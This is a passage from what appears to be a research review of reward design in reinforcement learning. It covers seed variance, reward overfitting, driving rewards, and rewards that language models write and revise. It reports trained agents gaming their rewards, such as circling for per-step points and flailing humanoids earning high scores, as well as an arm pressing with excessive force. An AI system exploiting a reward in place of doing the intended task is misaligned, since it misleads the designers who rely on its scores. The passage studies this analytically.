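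That reversal is hard to interpret. Atasever and colleagues report the spread over 20 trials of a trained policy, not over training runs with different seeds, so luck in training could explain some of the differences between the models. All the tests were in simulation.

### Behaviour without a known structure

A clock-based reward suits walking because walking repeats. Siekmann and colleagues thought a modified version might also work for one-off movements. *WoCoCo* (2024) takes a similar approach to tasks such as jumping between stepping stones. It divides the task into stages, each with a set of contacts the robot must make and a further goal such as holding the upper body upright. The designer, or a separate planning program, must supply the sequence of contacts.

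In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) tried to get the sequence from a video. A language model that can interpret images lists the video's events, such as a hand approaching a cube and moving it to a target, and turns the list into temporal-logic rules. Successful robot runs then supply the distances and time limits for these rules. Rules about short stretches of time give a reward at every step. A longer rule for the whole task gives a bonus only the first time the robot reaches each new stage, so the robot can't keep collecting it by going back and forth, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

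Atasever and colleagues compared this method with the benchmark's hand-made reward and with Text2Reward on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average share of trials in which the robot succeeded at some point and the average share in which the task was still complete at the end.

| Reward | Succeeded at some point | Complete at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Video2STL | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Hand-made | 81.5% | 59.5% |
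| Text2Reward | 65.0% | 42.3% |

The averages hide a large failure on one task, standing a peg upright. Video2STL succeeded at some point in 59 per cent of trials, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5 per cent, against 47 per cent with the hand-made reward. The rule derived from the video was stricter than the benchmark's because it also required the robot to let go of the peg. The rule had the right sequence of events, but its threshold for "upright", fitted from successful runs, allowed a tilt of 15.9 degrees. The peg tips over at 11.8 degrees, so the robot released it too early.

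The method also has limits that better thresholds would not remove. The language model can use only a fixed vocabulary, with 11 terms for handling objects, and must report anything it cannot express in those terms. Fitting the thresholds requires runs in which a robot has already done the task. A designer with neither a video nor a successful run would have to work out the sequence by hand.

Rules can describe a behaviour that nobody has seen, but they don't show whether it is a good one. Two of DeFazio and colleagues' six gaits were new, and the robot learned both from a few lines of logic. One of them, the half-bound, used the most energy of the six on flat ground. By contrast, the penalty on mechanical power that Kordos and colleagues used led their robot to a trot without any description of one, but it gives a designer no direct way to specify a different gait.

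## Does the variation come from the reward or from the learning algorithm?

Supporters of rules with adjustable settings blame vague rewards for producing very different policies. Researchers who study reproducibility in reinforcement learning have mostly blamed the learning algorithm for the variation, because its returns often differ widely between runs on benchmarks with a fixed reward function.

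The source of the variation determines what a designer should fix. If runs produce different gaits that earn the same return, a more specific reward can make the gaits more alike. But it won't get a run out of a local optimum unless the new terms also make the search easier.

### Splitting the variance

Heess and colleagues saw signs of both causes among their humanoids. The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, gives a way to estimate how much each contributes. Let B be a measure of behaviour, such as steps per second, and R the return of a run. Then

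Var(B) = Var(E[B | R]) + E[Var(B | R)]

When the runs are grouped by return, the first term is the variance of the groups' average behaviours. This variation goes with differences in return, so it points to failed learning. The second term is the variance within each group, averaged over all runs. This variation remains at equal return, so it points to an underspecified reward.

Here is an invented case with four runs.

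| Run | Return | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 1 |

The mean is 2 steps per second, and the squared distances from it are 0, 4, 1 and 1, so the total variance is 1.5. The two groups average 3 and 1, each 1 away from the overall mean, so the variance between return levels is 1.0. The variance within groups is 1 at return 100 and 0 at return 60, which averages 0.5. Two thirds of the variation is therefore associated with failed learning, and one third occurs at equal return.

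These shares don't predict how much improving the search or the reward would reduce the variance. If a better search raised the returns of runs 3 and 4 to 100, with one run at 2 steps per second and the other at 4, the variance would fall only to 1.0, all of it between runs with equal return. If a more specific reward instead made both good runs step at 2, the variance would fall to 0.25, but if it made both step at 4, the variance would rise to 2.25.

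The second term can also include variation from failed learning. If runs 3 and 4 had stepped at 1 and 3, the difference between them would count towards the second term, even though both runs were stuck. Only variation among runs whose returns are close to the best known is good evidence of an underspecified reward.

Real returns are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst has to choose a tolerance within which they count as equal. If runs 1 and 2 had scored 99 and 101, a strict tolerance would put them in separate groups and attribute all the variance to failed learning, while a very lenient one would put all four runs in one group and attribute all of it to the reward. The safest course is to set the tolerance before looking at the gaits, and to make it no smaller than the random error in measuring a policy's return.

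### Early studies of random seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a standard learning algorithm at the time, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The averages differed so much that a statistical test indicated they came from different distributions (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the result shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five seeds.

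Two other results from Henderson and colleagues suggest more directly that the learning algorithm contributes to the variation. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network size and the same reward, averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The researchers also multiplied every reward by a constant before training with another algorithm, DDPG. This scaling cannot change which policy is best, yet in one example DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. But the researchers compared only returns, so two training runs with similar returns would have counted as identical even if the learned movements differed.

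A later study with 40 seeds per task, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), found that a few failed runs can account for most of the variance. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of these still had not improved after 1,000. The other runs differed relatively little. The failed runs fell behind early, which suggests a problem at the start of training. Adding a reward term that favoured one working gait over another would not help a run that never learned to walk.

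The largest of these early tests used 100 seeds per task. Mania and colleagues trained policies by random search, which changes the policy's weights at random and moves them towards the changes that earned more reward. The policies were linear and all their weights started at zero, so neither neural networks nor initial weights could have caused the variation. The seed affected only the random changes and the simulator. About 70 per cent of runs succeeded, except on the Walker2d task, where only 20 per cent did. The method had reached its target return on Walker2d in an earlier test with three seeds, but Mania and colleagues had chosen the hyperparameters on those same seeds, which probably made the method look more reliable than it was.

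The humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or swirled came from the random seeds on which training was slow. After a fixed amount of training, humanoids with these odd gaits had low returns, which suggests that learning had failed. However, Mania and colleagues distinguish runs stuck at a local optimum from runs that would reach a high return if training continued. If a one-legged hopper eventually scores as well as a runner, its gait is evidence that the reward was underspecified. Whether the variation is attributed to the reward or to the learning algorithm can therefore depend on when training stops.

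### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers have to look deliberately for variation between models with equal scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for models that learn from labelled examples instead of rewards. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained each model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed. Then they ran stress tests, for example on a subgroup of patients, on distorted images, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Models with matching scores on ordinary tests differed on the stress tests in every field the researchers tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

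D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural fault, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model with the best possible score would use them. A structural fault should appear in every model trained the same way, whereas an underspecified procedure produces models with different faults.

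This reasoning is less reliable for robots. The foot-tapping that Fu and colleagues saw in every policy looks like a structural fault, but it came from an underspecified reward, so agreement between runs cannot prove that a reward is specific.

The amount of variation found between runs can depend on which movements are measured. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (September 2026) describes a simulated, muscle-driven human body that learned to sprint without copying a recording. Across five seeds, it covered between 98 and 101 metres in 10 seconds. The hips moved alike in all five runs, but the arms varied, and two runs developed a pronounced arm swing. Measuring only the legs would therefore have shown no variation to explain. The researchers expect a symmetrical gait to be faster, so the lopsided arm swings may slow the runner slightly, but too little for training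 to remove them.

Differences of this kind can decide whether a policy works outside the simulator. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot arms learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some random seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation, but it required precise timing and often failed on the real robot. The researchers trained several policies, added random errors to their actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success in this test correlated well with success on the real robot. Training with larger action errors might have prevented the problem, because dropping the peg would then have earned less reward than a steadier method.

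Changing the learning algorithm can also make separate runs produce similar behaviour. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's actions, and adjust its weight automatically. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this adjustment with a method called QED. Three simulated cheetahs trained with QED moved visibly alike, unlike three trained with the usual adjustment. An underspecified reward permits several behaviours, but the learning algorithm determines whether different runs end up with different ones. More entropy makes behaviour more consistent but can reduce performance. The bonus is also part of what training maximises, so one could argue that it breaks ties in much the same way as an extra reward term.

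### Failed learning and missing information

Some recent studies that repeat training with different seeds show variation that a more specific reward would not remove. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained agents to reach any chosen square on an open 8 × 8 grid and rewarded them only for arriving. The 20 runs differed only in their seeds. On average, the agents succeeded on 44 per cent of start and goal combinations, but individual runs ranged from 26 to 67 per cent.

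The longest trip on this grid takes 14 moves and the agents had 16, so a perfect policy would always succeed. Even the best run succeeded far less often. The reward clearly distinguishes arriving from not arriving, so these differences in success come from the agents' failure to learn.

Dash also traced how the policies failed. With exploration switched off, each policy sends the agent from any square to one fixed next square, so its behaviour can be drawn as arrows between squares. The arrows lead the agent to the goal, to a square where it gets stuck, or into a loop. The agent usually failed to reach a goal if half or fewer of the squares next to it had arrows into it. This rule identified 93 per cent of the low-success goals, and 92 per cent of the goals it flagged had low success.

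Changing the learning algorithm narrowed the range of success rates much more than changing how often the agents practised difficult goals. When the agents learned from the total reward of each episode instead of updating their estimates from one step to the next, success ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. When they practised the difficult goals near the edge more often, it ranged from 15 to 70 per cent, about as widely as before.

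An agent may also fail because it lacks information. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated patient whose symptoms tend to worsen. Medicine brings temporary relief but has side effects. Visiting certain gene sites in a fixed order starts a lasting recovery. The reward is higher when symptoms are milder, but the agent does not observe how much of the sequence it has completed. Each version was trained with the same reward and 50 seeds.

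| Version | Average final return | Runs that started recovery in most test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, progress hidden | 32.0 | 50% |
| Q-learning, progress given | 83.7 | 100% |
| Q-learning, progress inferred from experience | 83.6 | 100% |
| Deep network, current observation only | 10.6 | 0% |
| Deep network, last four observations | 38.1 | 68% |

Without the hidden information, the Q-learning runs split into a cluster with low returns and a broad spread with higher ones. Adding the information brought their returns close together at the top, although the reward and the basic learning method stayed the same. A decomposition using the law of total variance would still attribute the original split to failed learning, because the returns differed and the first term covers anything that keeps a run from the best return, including poor observations. Siekmann and colleagues avoided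 a similar problem by giving their policies a clock signal.

The deep network with only the current observation was the most consistent failure in the table, since none of its 50 runs learned to start recovery in most episodes. In the version with four observations, 39 of the 50 runs fell at least once during the last 20 of 501 checkpoints from starting recovery in 90 per cent or more of episodes to 20 per cent or less. An analyst who tested only the last checkpoint might mistake these swings within a run for stable differences between runs.

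### A score that exaggerates differences

In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (October 2026), Shah, Chung and colleagues rewarded a simulated one-legged hopper for forward speed and for staying in poses that are unstable but controllable, such as standing upright. They then scored it with the benchmark's own hand-designed reward. The scores seem at first to vary widely, with an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.38.

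| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.39 | 0.38 | 97% |
| Forward speed (m/s) | 1.47 | 0.33 | 22% |
| Torso height (m) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 21% |

The benchmark score drops to zero whenever the torso is outside a set height range. The hopper hopped upright in all ten trials, but in some it crouched too low to score. A hopper just below the height limit could score zero while looking almost identical to one just above it. A simulated walker trained in the same way stayed within its height range and scored 0.60, with a standard deviation of only 0.03.

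Shah and colleagues also report little about variation between training runs. They refer to ten seeds but don't state how many training runs produced the policies they tested. The figures in the table come from ten evaluations of trained policies, so some of the spread may come from different starting positions for the same policy.

The same benchmark score could mislead an analyst in the opposite direction. Hoppers trained first on curiosity (a reward for surprising events) and then on speed all scored zero on the benchmark, while their speeds averaged 1.52 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.55. Grouping them by benchmark score would make all the variation in speed seem to come from an underspecified reward, even though they were not trained on that score. To test whether a reward is underspecified, the analyst has to group runs by their return on the reward used in training.

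### Two rewards for a language model

The same problems arise when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should join a conversation or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. One reward gave 1 for each correct decision. The other was intended to make the decision depend on the reasoning, so it added 0.3 if the decision was correct and cutting the reasoning short would have changed it.

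To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they either cut it off halfway or replaced it with neutral text of the same length. If the content matters, cutting should change fewer decisions than replacing. Before training, cutting changed 27.7 per cent of decisions and replacing changed 40.3 per cent, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. The table shows this gap after training, with three runs for each reward.

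| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| With the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

Comparing only the second run of each would suggest that the bonus adds 18 points, while comparing only the third runs would suggest that it does harm. Mendi and Bent found that all six gaps, including the negative one, were statistically significant when tested over evaluation examples. More examples would not have helped, because they would only measure the same policies more precisely. They conclude that comparisons between rewards should treat the training run, not the example, as the unit of evidence.

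The law of total variance also applies when the runs are grouped by reward instead of return. About 21 per cent of the variance among the six gaps is then between the two groups. With three runs in each group, chance alone would produce 20 per cent on average, so these runs give no evidence that the bonus changed the gap.

The runs may be slightly more informative about underspecification. Runs with the first reward, which does not depend on how much the reasoning matters, spread over 18 points. Runs with the second, which measures this crudely, spread over less than 5. An underspecified reward would produce this pattern. But if the gaps follow a normal distribution, two sets of three runs would differ this much in variance by chance about one time in eight.

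The learning algorithm may also have contributed to the variation. It sampled eight answers to each prompt and learned from the differences between their rewards. For about 15 out of 16 prompts, all eight answers earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Mendi and Bent increased the useful signal five- to tenfold, but decision quality stayed on the same plateau. They did not test whether the stronger signal made separate runs more alike.

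### What a sound test needs

More runs of one set-up can show that gaits vary at equal return, but a designer also needs to know whether changing the reward or changing the learning algorithm would reduce that variation. This requires two experiments, one that changes the algorithm while keeping the reward fixed and one that does the reverse. The results will differ depending on whether the reward or the algorithm causes the variation.

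| Change | If some runs were stuck | If the reward was underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or broader search, same reward | Low returns rise | High returns stay level and gaits still differ |
| New term that favours one gait, same learner | Little change, unless the term helps the search | Gaits converge with little or no gain in the original return |

The exception in the table matters because an added term can both break ties between policies that the original reward scores equally and help the search. Scoring the new policies with the original reward helps separate these effects. For example, Mahankali and colleagues' energy objective raised the robot's top speed, which breaking a tie could not have done.

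Everything else has to stay the same, including the body, simulator, observations, rule for ending an episode and number of training steps. Otherwise a change in what the policy observes, like the one Corazza and colleagues made, could look like an effect of the reward. Each policy should also face the same test episodes.

The number of seeds needed depends on how rare a behaviour the designer wants to detect. If one run in five produces a hop, a set of five runs will contain no hops about a third of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring that risk below 5 per cent. Fewer runs can still reveal a large effect, but they cannot show that the variation has gone.

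Testing one policy repeatedly is different from comparing policies trained with different seeds. *Let's Play Again* (2019) draws this distinction for agents that play Atari games, and *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) applies it to a robot arm that learned by imitation. When the arm was trained with a method called ACT, policies from different seeds differed much as repeated tests of a single policy do. With another method, Diffusion Policy, the policies from two seeds both missed their first grasp, but one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 attempts, while the other reached it in 2 of 20. Without repeated tests, an analyst cannot separate the random variation of a single policy from the differences between policies.

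The measurements should include the training return, the task metric and several movement features, all chosen in advance. For a humanoid, the movement features should cover the arms as well as the legs. Stress tests such as pushes or action errors can reveal differences that these measurements miss. Tests at several checkpoints show whether a gait stays the same as training continues.

Xing and colleagues did part of such a test when they got a trot or a bound from the same reward by changing the stored examples. The next step is to compare the returns of the two gaits. If the returns are equal, the reward doesn't favour either gait, and adding one more term could determine which is learned. If bounding has a lower return, the bounding runs are stuck at a local optimum, and the reward already favours the trot.

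## Do tuned rewards hold up under other algorithms, settings and judges?

A designer who has tuned a reward until a robot trots has usually tested it with one learning algorithm and one set of hyperparameters, and against one person's idea of a good trot. If any of these changes, the reward may stop working. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how severe this problem can be and surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

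### Rankings that change with the settings

Booth and colleagues define reward overfitting by analogy with supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Here the set-ups that the designer tunes with take the place of the training data. A set-up consists of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of policies trained with reward r in the set-ups D. Reward r₁ is overfit to the set-ups D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

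M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of set-ups. A drop in performance is not enough to show overfitting, since a poor algorithm may learn badly from every reward. Some other reward has to do better across the wider range.

The test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each condition: [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The plain reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], adds up to the task metric over an episode.

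Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by the total number of steps without hunger during training, averaged over ten runs, then changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms, using 107 rewards that people had written.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings score about 0, and reversed rankings score −1.

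| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Even a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

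The discount factor is the least surprising case, because changing it changes the problem. At 0.5, a meal ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the best policy may differ. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so its tau of 0.11 is better evidence that how well a reward works can depend on how the agent learns. Random variation between runs also lowers tau, especially among rewards of similar quality. Ranking the rewards twice under identical settings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

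Booth and colleagues reran the extreme cases and still found large differences, so noise cannot explain them. Over 1,000 new runs, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 12,600 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8, out of a possible 400,000. Another reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], originally gave 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was bound to shrink because the researchers had picked the largest of many, but DDQN's average was still about nine times A2C's.

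PPO and A2C agreed most closely, and the plain reward was the best of the 107 for both. This supports rewarding only the goal, but other rewards did better with DDQN and Q-learning. The score covers all of training, so it favours rewards that produce fast learning as well as those that produce a good final policy.

### What experts did

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, work on the same task for an hour each. The participants chose an algorithm, its hyperparameters and a reward, and tried about four rewards on average. Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, 97 per cent of participants shaped theirs.

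The researchers checked the submitted rewards by computing the best policy for each one directly, so that luck in training could not affect the results. The best policy did the task as well as possible for 83 per cent of the rewards when food and water were close together, but for only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. But a discarded reward counted as better if it scored 20,000 more over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps out of 200 per episode, with any one of the three algorithms, so some of the 15 cases are probably mild.

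The most common error was to score how good each condition is, as if marking an exam, and forget that the agent adds up the marks. In the recordings, 83 per cent of participants reasoned in this way and only 30 per cent mentioned accumulation. One participant chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which puts the four conditions in a sensible order. A rough calculation for the 4 × 4 grid shows what goes wrong:

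- **Staying at the water:** an agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty on about nine steps in ten, and earns about 0.45 per step.
- **Food three steps away:** the agent gets there without becoming thirsty 73 per cent of the time, and then eats for about ten steps at 1 point each. Counting the walks and the failed trips, it earns about 0.67 per step, so going to eat is better.
- **Food nine steps away:** only 39 per cent of trips succeed and the walks are longer. The average falls to about 0.41, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

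The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being merely hungry would keep the agent at the water, but still did not avoid the problem.

All of these results come from one small environment with a four-number reward and a known task metric. They show that overfitting can be severe, but they don't measure how severe it is for robots. Some robot rewards have carried over well. Seo and colleagues used nearly the same short reward with three algorithms and two humanoids. But nobody has ranked thousands of locomotion rewards under different settings, and most robot designers report only their final reward.

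Overfitting also distorts comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward for a new algorithm, then removes one component and sees performance fall. The component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the original version. Booth and colleagues therefore advise designers to define two rewards, one to state the task and another as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Designers should use only the first to compare algorithms.

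### Rewards for self-driving cars

Shaping is also common outside the laboratory grid. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on cars that learn to drive, about two thirds of them from leading robotics or machine-learning venues. They judged that 13 of the rewards clearly included shaping and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. According to Booth and colleagues, all the rewards in the survey were the product of trial and error.

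Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for finding faults in a reward, most of which a designer can make without training a policy. The first is to look for shaping that lacks a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. The second is to test whether the reward ranks two drives in the order people would agree on, and the third is to calculate how much risk of a crash is worth taking to arrive, according to the reward. Most of the published rewards failed the tests in these three checks, and in some tests all of them did.

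Driving has no agreed task metric, so deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement. A complete reward would have to weigh passengers' time against fuel, wear, the law and the safety of everyone nearby. Without an agreed metric, designers also lack the plain reward that Booth and colleagues' participants could have fallen back on.

### Handing the search to a language model

Booth and colleagues' participants had time for only a few attempts, whereas a program can try dozens of rewards and record what happened each time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares systems that do this. Its framework, BIRD, breaks them down into a common loop:

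1. A language model reads a description of the task and the environment, and proposes several rewards as computer code.
2. A program checks that the code runs, and trains a policy with each reward.
3. The system evaluates the policies, either with the benchmark's own score or by having a model watch video frames.
4. It usually keeps the best reward, and asks the language model to revise it in the light of the results.

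In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89 per cent success and the worst to none.

The researchers compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which breeds new rewards from several separate populations, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA, which never uses the benchmark score and relies on a model's judgement of the video, did best on the fourth group, which used humanoids. None of the other four methods was consistently better than the rest.

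The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. These were keeping the version of a policy that earned the most under its own reward, summarising the feedback, ranking rewards by task success, and showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation. With 30 tests, about one choice could appear to help by chance. Some of the choices that made no clear difference came from published methods, whose designers had presumably found them useful on their own tasks. Tuning the search procedure on a few tasks seems to carry the same risk as tuning a reward.

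A slightly larger search, over 24 configurations on four tasks, produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall. They kept those ranks when the development tasks were excluded, so the result carried over to other tasks. But all the methods used the same learning algorithm on each benchmark, so these results don't show whether the rewards would hold up under a different one.

The successful rewards did not have to resemble the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. The researchers measured the distance between the two on a scale where 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better scores. The search found rewards that worked with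 the algorithm at hand, which is useful, but the same results would be expected if the rewards were overfit.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated completion (whether the policy had done the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it had done it in the way they expected). Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks, walking and crawling through a tunnel.

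Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, the one supplied with the benchmark. The raters found all nine unnatural, and the videos show the humanoids flailing. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. Such movements can therefore earn a high reference reward whichever algorithm is used.

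Another policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. Such extremes were not typical of the sample. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 were rated very low for naturalness.

The two raters agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). These correlations come from only 24 and 17 clips, respectively, that both rated. Both raters also worked on the study, so the figures are weak evidence of how far people in general would agree. Disagreement also depended on the task. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, while the raters were much less sure what natural movement looks like for a robot arm.

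On poor policies, a vision-language model's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's. On the best policies, its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on such a model to judge policies therefore gets less reliable guidance as they improve. The model also rated clips that did not show the outcome that mattered, a mistake discovered only when people watched the videos.

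### Debugging rewards written by language models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why rewards written by language models go wrong. Their main tests use small grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

Two faults kept recurring. In the first, called reward flooding, small rewards for each step outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, finishing the task only about 5 per cent of the time. In the second, the language model made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. This fault disappeared when the researchers gave the model a complete description of the interface.

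They then had the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, revise its rewards after short test runs. A program checked for warning signs, such as a high average reward with a low success rate, and sent its findings to the model. The table shows the average success rate on two tasks.

| Source of the reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% |
| Language model, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
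| Revised after seeing only the success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with a general list of common faults as well | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement over bare numbers came from the general list, and the further gain from specific warnings was not statistically clear. In a stricter test, the model received the list and the full interface description before its first attempt. Across three language models and two tasks, the effect of revision then ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain. Still, telling the model about common faults in advance may provide much of the benefit of repeated revision.

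Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of the reward and the random seed by training agents with every combination of five generated rewards and five seeds. On DoorKey, the reward accounted for about 96 per cent of the variance in success. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the reward accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance and the seed for 30 per cent, with the rest due to interactions and noise. The hopper estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that improving the reward helps most on tasks where a poor one prevents the agent from ever finding the goal.

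The warning system did harm on the hopper and a simulated cheetah. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and reported cheating in every round. In response, the language model removed reward terms that worked. When the researchers replaced this check with one that followed the trend in returns, the false alarms stopped, but the results were no better than from a single attempt.

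### Separate rewards for separate environments

In Booth and colleagues' study, many rewards worked in one layout and failed in another. Changing the weights to fix a reward in the second layout may break it in the first. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers what the designer probably wants in general.

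The program treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward, which it never observes. It assumes that the designer usually picks a reward that leads to good behaviour in that environment, with occasional mistakes. If the true reward has weights θ, the probability that the designer writes reward r in environment M is

P(r | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ; θ))

where ξ is the best path in M under the written reward r, and R(ξ; θ) is how much that path is worth under the true one. A larger β means that the designer makes fewer mistakes. The program multiplies these probabilities over all the environments, combines them with a prior, and plans with the average of the weights that remain plausible.

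Suppose a designer writes one reward for a room with a vase and no people, and another for a room with a person and no vase. In the first room, the weight for keeping away from people doesn't affect the path, so the designer could have written any number for it. The program therefore takes that weight from the second room's reward. A robot that used the first reward everywhere would act on the arbitrary number even when people were present.

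Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on planning paths for a robot arm. On average, it took 51.4 per cent less time than writing one reward for all environments. The resulting behaviour also lost 69.8 per cent less value relative to the best possible behaviour in new environments. In further grid-world tests, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. It helped little when every environment contained all five, because the designer had to weigh all of them each time.

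The researchers showed participants the path they wanted the robot to take, so participants didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. The method also relied on a planner that finds the best path for any given weights. With reinforcement learning, finding each path would require a training run, which might end in a local optimum.

### Checking a reward against people's rankings

Another remedy tests a reward before any agent learns from it. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, compares a person's ranking of several recorded behaviours with the ranking implied by their returns. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

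(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's and the reward's rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

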